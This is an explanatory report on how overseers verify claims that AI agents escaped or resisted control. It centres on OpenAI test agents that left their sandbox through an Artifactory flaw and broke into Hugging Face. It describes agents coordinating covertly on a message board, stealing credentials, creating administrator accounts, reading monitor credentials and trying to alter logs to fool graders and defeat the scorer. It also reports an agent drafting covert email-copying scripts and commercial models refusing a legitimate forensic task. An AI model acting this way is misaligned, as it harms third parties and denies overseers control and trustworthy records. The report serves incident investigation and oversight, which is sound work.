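# Verifying and responding to reports that an AI system has escaped or resisted human control

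## What a loss-of-control report claims

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software and tools that let it take many actions towards a goal with little supervision, such as running programs, browsing websites, sending messages and filling in forms. Loss of control most commonly means a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop such a system. The phrase comes from arguments about machines that did not yet exist, but in 2025 and 2026 developers, journalists and public bodies started applying it to particular events in which agents had left the computing environments meant to hold them, gone against their instructions or, in experiments, resisted shutdown. The overseer is whoever has to work out whether a report of such an event is true and what to do about it, usually before all the evidence is in. This may be a company's safety team, an outside investigator or a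 public authority. The operator is the organisation that was running the agent at the time.

Take a small example from Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). A man asked his agent to move him up a gym's waitlist. The agent discovered that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it used the flaw to remove a stranger from the list. This sounds like a single fact, but it contains at least six claims, and each needs its own proof:

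1. **The event happened.** A stranger lost a place at a certain time. The booking system's own records would show this, whatever the man or his agent reports.
2. **An AI system did it.** The stranger might have cancelled, or a member of staff, or the man himself. Establishing which system, and whose, carried out an action is attribution.
3. **Nobody instructed it.** The man asked for a better place in the queue. It matters whether he also told the agent to do whatever it took, and whether some outsider had planted an instruction on a page that the agent read.
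4. **It crossed a stated or implied limit.** No rule in the software forbade the cancellation, which is why it worked. The limit was an implied one, that customers do not cancel each other's bookings, and an overseer has to argue for an implied limit because no log will display it.
5. **It is over, or it is still going on.** The agent may have finished, or it may still be watching the list and ready to do the same tomorrow.
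6. **The operator can still stop it.** Closing a session probably ends a gym-booking agent. If the agent has started other programs or holds passwords to other services, somebody has to check.

In real cases, these claims are settled at different times. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported an intrusion in July 2026, but OpenAI did not confirm that its agents were responsible until five days later, according to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. In another case, the event and the culprit are clear, but it is harder to determine whether the agent crossed a limit. Hindustan Times reported in November 2026 that Opus 4.7, a model made by Anthropic, had reached a real business with a name similar to that of its fictional target during an evaluation that was mistakenly connected to the internet. When testers have drawn a limit in the wrong place, whether an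 agent crossed it depends as much on their instructions as on the agent.

### The technical vocabulary

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. This matters for the sixth claim because "escape" in a headline can mean either that an AI system reached outside networks or that its weights were copied elsewhere. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that in the Hugging Face case, the agents reached the open internet and another company's networks while their weights kept running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could therefore still switch off the machines that ran them. That would not have been enough if the weights had left as well.

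A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep an agent apart from other systems. Developers use sandboxes to test skills, such as hacking, that they do not want the agent to use on a real network. A sandbox may have deliberate openings because the agent needs files and tools for its task. An overseer who hears that an agent "left its sandbox" should therefore ask which boundary it passed and whether that boundary was ever closed.

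A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from start to stop. Developers may do thousands of runs, and a report of misbehaviour means little without the number, because misbehaviour once in ten runs calls for a different response than once in ten thousand. Runs are also hard to repeat. Participants in a May 2026 workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) noted that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A second run without the misbehaviour therefore does not refute a report about the first.

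A transcript records the agent's actions during a run and the results it received. It also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text the model produces before it acts or answers, if the operator keeps that text. Because the chain of thought may not reflect everything that drives the model's behaviour, transcripts are better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it.

### Four definitions

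Even after an overseer has resolved all six claims, whether the case counts as loss of control depends on which definition they use, because the definitions measure different things.

Three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published the newest official definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which calls the event an "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", but the label implies nothing about how capable the system is. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise explicit or implicit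 policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to define the task's scope or to ensure human oversight. The incident may or may not affect anyone outside. A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Under this definition, the AI system is the source of the harm in a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident. An agent that breaks into another company's computers causes both. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment, moves a machine it should not move or writes to strangers without permission may cause only a control incident.

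The other is the word "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. If an agent obeys a malicious prompt that an attacker hid in a web page, or if someone has built a hidden trigger into the model, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* takes the question to be whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The distinction is useful because a hijacked agent needs different repairs from one that went off course by itself. But the co-founder of the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, considers the exclusion a blind spot, and for victims it is one, because the damage is the same either way. The exclusion also makes early labels provisional, because nobody can apply it until they know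 what the agent had read.

The US definition refers to limits set by the operator, but in the gym case the agent crossed a limit set by the gym. Calling this a control incident therefore requires a plausible but additional assumption that any operator implicitly forbids its agent to harm bystanders.

RAND, a US research institute, had used the phrase in a stronger sense a year earlier. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies it to situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, and this leads to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Under this definition, a failure of oversight counts as loss of control only if it has such consequences.

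Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses an even stricter definition, taken from the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. One or more general-purpose systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be either extremely costly or impossible. (The 2025 edition said "no clear path to regaining control", as quoted by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*.) Gruetzemacher divides the extremely costly cases by cause. In adversarial loss of control, a system intentionally works to undermine human control. Accidental loss of control results from how the systems are used, either because people come to depend on AI so heavily that they can no longer agree to turn it off or because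 many agents interact faster than anyone can supervise. He separates the two because an adversary adapts to the response, whereas a runaway interaction stops once someone breaks the connection. He acknowledges that other frameworks use the term more broadly and that he deliberately chose a definition that favours extreme scenarios.

The fourth definition comes from *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a panel of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly. In the panel's view, control is lost when people cannot "reliably" steer an AI system that acts autonomously, keep it within limits or halt it. This definition depends on what the people in charge can do, and doesn't require damage or a high cost of recovery. Because of the word "reliably", it can apply even if they can sometimes stop the system.

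### One borderline case

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents, after a reset of its context (the text it has to work with), had written scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts and sent no email. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI suspected a side effect of training meant to make models resist planted prompts, but said it was uncertain.

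Under the US definition, this is best classed as a near-miss. Writing the scripts was an action, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone directed it; an unintended effect of the operator's training is not an instruction. Arguably, drafting a tool for covert copying already breaches an implicit policy and is significant enough to make this a full incident. The agencies leave "significant" to judgement. If investigators later found that a planted prompt had caused the behaviour, the case would no longer belong in the category.

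It fails RAND's test, since no consequence followed, and it fails Gruetzemacher's by a wide margin, since there was no control to regain.

It isn't yet clear whether the event meets the UN panel's definition, and I think this is the most instructive of the four results. If a working safeguard would have blocked the scripts, the operator could constrain the agent. If the email stayed private only because the agent happened not to run what it had written, the operator was relying on luck that time. The event looks the same in both cases, so an overseer can tell them apart only by learning what would have happened if the agent had run the scripts, which requires tests as well as records.

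*The Missing Boundary* (2026) takes a fifth approach, which requires an observable external effect. Control is lost when an agent takes an action that the operator has not authorised in that state, the action changes the outside world, and no prevention mechanism interrupts the change. Unsafe intentions and attempts that a safeguard blocks do not count. An auditor can therefore check the state of the environment without trusting the model's account of itself. The email scripts do not meet this definition, and the gym cancellation meets it only if somebody has settled what the agent was authorised to do, which nobody had written down in that case. The dispute about implied limits therefore remains, as a dispute about which actions belong in the authorised set.

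### Why one phrase covers so much

*The Missing Boundary* could apply the term "loss of control" to a test agent that strays for an hour and changes something it should not. Gruetzemacher's definition reserves the term for a system that people can stop only at enormous cost, if at all. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) traces part of the confusion to older literature, including work by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that treated control as a threshold: a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or escapes it and threatens humanity's existence. In November 2026, Russell himself used the phrase for something much smaller when he told a conference that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. His example was OpenAI's loss of part of its own computing infrastructure to its agents.

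In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) try to separate the senses of "loss of control" by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), which gives them three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, up to human extinction. They warn that the boundaries are inexact, and they found no agreed meaning in other industries either. In aviation, for example, the term can mean that an aircraft has left its flight path or that a remote pilot can no longer command it.

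Mixing the degrees of loss of control makes later warnings less credible. If a newspaper reports a hundred losses of control and readers later learn that nearly all were deviations, they will discount the next report, even if that one is serious. Stix and colleagues call this the risk of "crying wolf". Mixing the degrees can also make reassurances misleading. An operator that halts a stray agent can truthfully say that it never lost control in Gruetzemacher's sense, but listeners may take this as evidence that it could halt a more capable agent. In the Hugging Face case, the UN panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it held that stopping one incident gives no assurance that people will keep control of more capable systems.

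The confusion causes practical problems because people often use the label in place of a clear threshold for emergency response. Somani and colleagues found that industry safety frameworks don't clearly define when an incident should trigger one. Until they do, an overseer learns more from six separate answers than from the words "loss of control".

### What each overseer can see

Loss of control also depends on whose control is meant. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines it from the developer's viewpoint, as occurring when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A company whose server an agent has just entered has a different viewpoint and different records.

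The developer can usually see more of what happened than anyone else. When it also runs the agent, it holds the transcripts, the weights and the off switch, which makes it the main source of evidence on whether anyone instructed the agent and whether anyone can still stop it. But it also has a stake in the answer, and it can't see everything. Somani and colleagues note that models may behave differently in tests than in use, and that once a developer has released a model openly, others can run and modify it with little oversight.

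An outside tester has complete records of its own tests, but for an incident inside a company it depends on what the company shares. After the July intrusion, OpenAI engaged two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its agents' behaviour. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, METR said explicitly that its review would be brief and would cover specific questions, not a full root-cause investigation.

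An affected third party has its own audit logs, which show what arrived and what changed. The TechRadar article argues that these logs deserve particular trust because the receiving system writes them, not the agent. They are strong evidence that an event happened and some evidence of whether it continues, but they contain almost nothing about the agent's instructions, which the vendor holds. The third party may also not know there is anything to investigate. According to the same article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach there.

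A cloud provider, which rents out the computers an agent runs on, can see accounts, machines and traffic, and can cut them off. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that ordinary network and identity monitoring may miss planted prompts, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. They also doubted that isolating one machine would be enough when an agent can use several connected services. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that they called for clear responsibilities across vendors and access to useful evidence, which suggests that responders often have neither.

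Governments start with the least direct evidence but have the most power to demand it. After the July intrusion, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives requested a briefing from OpenAI, and a group of state attorneys general instructed the company to preserve its records. A government can also compare reports that companies do not share with one another. Even so, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

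## Technical records: how the Hugging Face intrusion was traced

In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by an AI agent it could not identify, while OpenAI was investigating some of its own agents that had taken over part of its research network. On 20 July, the two companies compared records and discovered that they were investigating the same episode. Both later published long accounts, so an overseer can see which records settled which claims and which claims still depend on one company's word.

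The agents came from an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most its models could do, and in sandboxes without direct internet access. OpenAI deliberately left one opening in the sandboxes so that agents could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a storage service from the company JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes how agents exploited flaws in this service to reach the internet. They then used leaked credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove identity to a service) and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they expected to find answers to their tasks.

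Investigators of an intrusion like this work mostly with network records, which show that one machine contacted another, and access logs, which show what an account did. Credential use shows that somebody had a key, but not who had it. Run records link an action to a specific attempt by a specific model, and normally only the operator has them. The timeline below relies on OpenAI's report for events inside OpenAI.

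| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event | Record and its holder | What the record left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a stray file to Artifactory | Storage records, OpenAI | Whether the file had any purpose |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there asking for a missing file | Stored file, OpenAI | Whether other agents would read it |
| 26 May | Agents reach outside websites through Artifactory | Network requests, OpenAI | What the agents were after |
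| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags scanning of the internal network | Network alert, OpenAI | Whether the scanning belonged to the test |
| 5 July | Responders looking into an outage find an unauthorised administrator | Account and configuration records, OpenAI | How far the agents were working together |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service | Network requests, OpenAI | Which outside systems they would enter |
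| 9 July | Agents run commands on a machine rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud company | Logs on that machine, which Hugging Face later recovered | Whose agents they were |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | Access and credential logs, Hugging Face; run records, OpenAI | In Hugging Face's logs, who was behind it; in OpenAI's, the full damage |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Its own log analysis | Which model, and whose |
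| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags odd use of identities inside OpenAI | Access alert, OpenAI | Any link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare findings | Credentials, a machine name and a storage account, both companies | Which model did what |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible | Preliminary findings, OpenAI | How many others the agents had reached |
| 27–28 July | Hugging Face publishes a forensic account; OpenAI reports four more affected accounts | Logs of both companies | What OpenAI had noticed earlier |
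| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports | Run records and transcripts, OpenAI | Anything that no surviving record captured |

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's monitoring software uses a language model to separate security signals from ordinary noise, and a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the sequence, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity in hours instead of the usual days. The company had first tried commercial models, but they refused the task because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator who pastes in attack commands from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own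 machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

The disclosure correctly reported that an autonomous agent had carried out the intrusion from end to end. The company described many thousands of small actions, spread over a swarm of short-lived computing environments, and tooling that looked like a framework for AI security research. It did not know which model was involved, but guessed that it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model without safeguards. Both guesses assumed that someone had intended an attack. The disclosure did not raise the possibility that the agent had escaped from a laboratory's own test.

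Hugging Face could detect the intrusion from unauthorized commands and credentials leaving its systems, but to attribute it, the company had to trace the connection back through other people's machines and accounts. The agents worked from the Modal customer's environment, passed data through public web services and logged in with the credentials of real Hugging Face users. Their techniques didn't help identify the operator either. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the speed and autonomy of the operator, "human or model", as new, but not the techniques. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could still blame only an "AI agent framework", without naming an operator.

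### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had the missing half of the evidence, some of it for weeks. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and agents accessing the internet against the rules. On the same day, agents in a different research workload used leaked tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents were therefore writing to Hugging Face's platform without permission more than six weeks before the July intrusion, though OpenAI has no evidence that this activity is connected to the intrusion.

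The alert of 27 June is harder to excuse. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. Although this diagnosis was largely correct, the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but a test of hacking skill produces alerts that look like hacking, so it would have been natural to read them as a sign that the test was working as intended.

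On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent was on the public internet again by another route. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time", though its own responders had described the board eight days before the service went offline. The people who could have acted on the records did not have them all together. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

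After Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

The investigation began on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving identities and permissions. Agents in new test runs were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI treats those attacks as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face compromise the week before. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's infrastructure that day, the company might have taken much longer to learn of the agents' role in the compromise.

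### How the two sets of records matched

OpenAI's responders followed a file from one of the attacks to an account on an outside storage platform, which the report calls Organization 1. The agents had been using somebody else's account there to store files. These included Hugging Face credentials, so on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two because its own investigators had found that the intruder took them. Willison (2026) reconstructs this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, using OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, and identifies it as the moment when OpenAI realised that it was investigating the same incident as Hugging Face.

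A shared credential suggests a link but is weak evidence on its own, because the agents had left stolen credentials where anyone could read them and an unrelated intruder could have picked up the same ones. Hugging Face then supplied two more matches. Its investigators had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (the network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory. The hostname is the strongest evidence of the three, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to involve a machine inside OpenAI's research network. Together, the three matches make coincidence very unlikely.

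But they show only that the activity passed through OpenAI. No outsider could have identified the models involved or what each did; that required OpenAI's run records. OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model trained for persistence, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it also sells. For example, one GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another read ten protected rows of a dataset. In all, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

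Other parties confirmed parts of the path from their own records. JFrog acknowledged that the flaw was in Artifactory, and Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that Artifactory's release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that a customer had left a code-running service open to the internet and that "the rogue agent" had used it (quoted in Willison, 2026).

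The most independent check came from a security firm with no part in the incident. In a sponsored SC Media article, *Dead drops in public*, the firm reports that its monitoring had automatically catalogued two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents stored tools and stolen files. The catalogue lists 544 objects, of which the firm retrieved 510, with upload times from 17:01 on 11 July to 01:38 the next morning. OpenAI's timeline has an agent running its first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on 11 July, just under an hour before the first of those uploads. Hugging Face's figures are also consistent with this timing. The daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* shows that activity peaked on 11 July, with 7,677 of the 17,613 recovered actions.

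The firm's files would not have been enough to trace the intrusion, though. They covered under nine of the campaign's roughly 108 hours, and the firm found nothing in them that distinguished the agents' toolkit from that of an attacker with much broader aims.

OpenAI also brought in outside reviewers. It hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's network, in Hugging Face's and to third parties. The technical report lists CrowdStrike among the experts retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers but does not set out its conclusions separately, so readers must rely on OpenAI's account of what CrowdStrike confirmed. METR (2026) examined a period that OpenAI had chosen, from 26 June to 13 July, and Redwood Research says the joint review left out the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure and OpenAI's own investigation.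 A reviewer who rereads OpenAI's logs can catch a misreading, but if the logs are incomplete, the review will be too. The public account of the missed warnings in May comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### Corrections to the first account

OpenAI (2026), in its statement of 21 July, got the central point right within a day of the match. Much of the rest changed:

- The statement described the agents' attack on Hugging Face's servers and added that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". On the later account, the team discovered an attack on OpenAI and learned of the connection by talking to Hugging Face.
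- It named no victim apart from Hugging Face. A week later OpenAI added four accounts on four other services, plus a few that agents had entered during other evaluations.
- It presented a breakout from "a highly isolated environment". The August report adds that agents had already reached the internet in May and that OpenAI had rebuilt the service once before the intrusion.
- It called the second model "pre-release", which suggested a product on its way to customers. On 28 July OpenAI said that the model was an internal prototype never intended for release. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that correction the wrong way round, as a prototype "meant for public release".

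Some revision is normal, because responders publish early so that others can protect themselves, and early estimates of scope are usually too small. But three of the four changes made the episode look worse for OpenAI than its first statement had, and an overseer should expect any operator reporting on itself to err in its own favor. Hugging Face, as the victim, had less reason to hold back. In late July, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page reconstruction with OpenAI's short list of updates. OpenAI's full report came four weeks later.

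### Working through the rival explanations

The same order of work applies in other cases. The first step is to preserve the records, which conflicts with repair because rebuilding a machine wipes it. OpenAI says it preserved Artifactory's storage on 5 July, but according to Willison's notes on the Black Hat talk, it deleted the agents' messages after the outage. Both can be true if the company copied the messages before removing them from the live service. The difference matters because those messages are the main evidence of how the agents cooperated.

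Investigators next merge the two companies' logs into a single timeline on a single clock, which exposes small conflicts that need an explanation. The replay in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* starts at 02:28 on 9 July, six hours before the first successful code execution on the Modal customer's machine listed in OpenAI's table. Perhaps Hugging Face counted attempts and OpenAI counted successes. If investigators found no such explanation, they would have to consider a second actor.

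Only then is it worth asking whether something other than a misbehaving AI system would fit the same timeline.

Everything Hugging Face knew on 16 July was consistent with a human intruder. Even the match with OpenAI's hostname does not rule one out, since a person who had broken into OpenAI could have attacked from there. Run records can rule out this possibility if they link each command to a model's output during a test, and OpenAI based its attribution on such records. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary in which Hugging Face also states that the maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in running the evaluation.

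Misconfiguration explains more of the incident than OpenAI's first statement suggested. According to The Hacker News, JFrog's release notes tie the critical attack to a setting that lets users in without logging in. The setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against using it in production. OpenAI's timeline includes anonymous access to the rebuilt service on 8 and 9 July, which suggests that the setting was on. OpenAI had also given many separate workloads one shared credential. But these mistakes don't account for what the agents did. The network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect, and the agent then found a way around them. If the sandbox had simply been connected to the internet by mistake, agents might instead have reached a real system believing it was their target.

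The most awkward alternative explanation is that the agents were following instructions, because OpenAI did tell them to hack. OpenAI says the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". According to OpenAI, however, nobody told the agents to leave the sandbox or attack another company, and the network restrictions were meant to keep them in. That is enough to make this a control incident under the US agencies' definition. OpenAI had both the wording of the tasks and the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face could only infer a motive from the files the agents looked for, and it qualified its conclusion with "as far as we were able to infer".

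### Would the usual safeguards have caught it?

The agents ran without the protections that customers' versions have. After the incident, OpenAI tested what those protections would have done. It reports that the standard instructions and software of its coding product could reduce models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task to less than one per cent of the baseline. It also says that a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run the company tested, and that the monitoring of agents' reasoning it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

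This is OpenAI's claim about its own products, and the company calls the first two experiments preliminary. OpenAI chose the runs, knew what it was looking for and gives no rate of false alarms, so nobody can tell how a busy team would have treated the warning. OpenAI's history is a better guide to that. On 27 June a tool raised an alert and people worked out the cause, but the run continued. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that responders are expected to pause an activity when they cannot quickly dismiss such an alert. This history is less useful for judging the standard instructions, which OpenAI uses to make such attacks less likely, or the reviewing model, which can block a risky action before it runs.

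### When the agent can reach the records

All of this assumes that the logs are accurate, but the agents controlled several machines that kept them. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created on OpenAI's systems. On 19 July, agents read 956 entries from the store where OpenAI kept passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm less than three hours earlier. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to keep the tool from detecting their activity. It does report that agents tried to alter their outputs and message logs to deceive the automatic graders, and that none of the attempts it observed changed what graders and monitors saw. This finding covers only observed attempts because a successful deletion would leave little evidence.

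The same doubt applies to Hugging Face's evidence. Its investigators worked partly from logs recovered from the Modal customer's machine, where the agents had full control, and the agents also held administrator rights in some of Hugging Face's own clusters. Statements that an investigator found "no evidence" of further harm therefore vary in strength. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, but the strength of that finding depends on what traces would have survived. It also verified that its published software packages were clean, a finding that relies less on logs because investigators checked the packages themselves.

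Matching records helps because an agent that wants to hide an action has to remove it consistently from every record, including ones it may not know about. Hugging Face routinely sends uploaded files to VirusTotal, an outside malware-scanning service, and according to SC Media the agents' files were still available to subscribers there afterwards. The agents could not have deleted those copies from inside Hugging Face's clusters. But VirusTotal received only the files the agents chose to upload, and most of the commands they ran have no comparable outside copy. Hugging Face therefore describes its 17,613 actions as the ones it could recover, so the figure is a minimum.

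## Agents' transcripts and outside investigators

Server logs showed which machines OpenAI's agents entered in July 2026, but not why hundreds of agents, each supposed to work alone on its own task, had targeted the same company. The best evidence of why is in the agents' transcripts, and the most thorough public reading of them is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests how dangerous AI systems could be, carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. Their report is best read like any other empirical study, with attention to how they got their data and where errors could have entered.

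### How the investigators worked

The three worked in OpenAI's offices for six days in total, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, though the original plan was for one two-day visit. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the material. The two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

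The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board that the agents had improvised inside Artifactory, OpenAI's package storage service, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw, unsummarized chains of thought. The message board had about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, that made up more than 70,000 separate messages and files. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The investigators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. About 95 per cent of the agents were an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could not run the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

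The transcripts did not record the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent saw a clock. To test the method, they hid known times and predicted them from neighbouring ones. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The hour-by-hour account is therefore fairly reliable, but a claim about which of two agents had an idea first may not be.

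### What they found

About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. About 700 of the 1,200 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon took part.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the hacking test's targets cannot be exploited through the flaw that the task specifies. Agents given these targets started looking for ways to cheat, and within hours of finding each other they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They held these answers back because they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer, the program that grades each run, would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its answer by the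 wrong route.

As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they already had. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat the check, and they broke into Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how it worked.

This changes the usual account, which was that the agents wanted to steal answers. The investigators had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The analysis found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other runs, so most were interested in both. When it assigned each agent one main motive, that motive was the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR did not have time to check these labels closely, and it acknowledges that the two motives are hard to separate, since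 an agent could use the record of another run for either purpose. The figures support the claim that interest in the scorer was the stronger motive, but not that the agents had no interest in answers.

The transcripts also help show whether anyone had instructed the agents to attack. Each agent's task instructions were to use only the specified flaw, with a warning that it would fail if it did anything else. This independently supports OpenAI's statement that nobody had asked for an attack on another company. But once on the board, agents received assignments from other agents, and some may have treated these as instructions. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The attack still counts as uninstructed under the US agencies' definition, because the assignments came from neither the operator nor an adversary. However, an investigator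 who reads only one agent's transcript may not find the reason for its behaviour, because that reason came from another agent.

### Checking that the transcripts were complete

For the first two visits, OpenAI selected transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which gave a set of about 285. To check how much of the agents' activity this set covered, the investigators drew messages at random from the board and looked for the run that had produced each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could find the run for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

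For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a much simpler rule: every ExploitGym run by the two models between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the main board. The investigators then drew another 100 messages and had an AI agent search for the exact action that wrote each of them. It found the action for 93. For six more it identified the agent, or a script that the agent had left running, but not the action. It could not trace the last one at all. (The itemised list in the report adds up to 101, so it probably counts one message twice.)

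METR concludes that agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, because 99 of the 100 messages led back to them, and that the dataset captures a bit over 90 per cent of that activity. The second figure is lower because some transcripts stop early and others lost stretches when the agent's computing environment reset.

A hundred messages may seem few when the board held more than 60,000, but the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its own size. Suppose that agents outside the dataset wrote a share *p* of the messages. The chance of drawing at most one of theirs in 100 is then

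(1 − *p*)^100 + 100*p*(1 − *p*)^99

and this drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 4.7 per cent. A larger missing share would be hard to reconcile with the result, so "over 95 per cent" is well founded, while "well over" is a best estimate that the sample alone does not prove. The other figure is looser. Finding 93 actions in 100 is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 86 and 97 per cent, although a separate estimate, that resets had erased 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity, fits with it.

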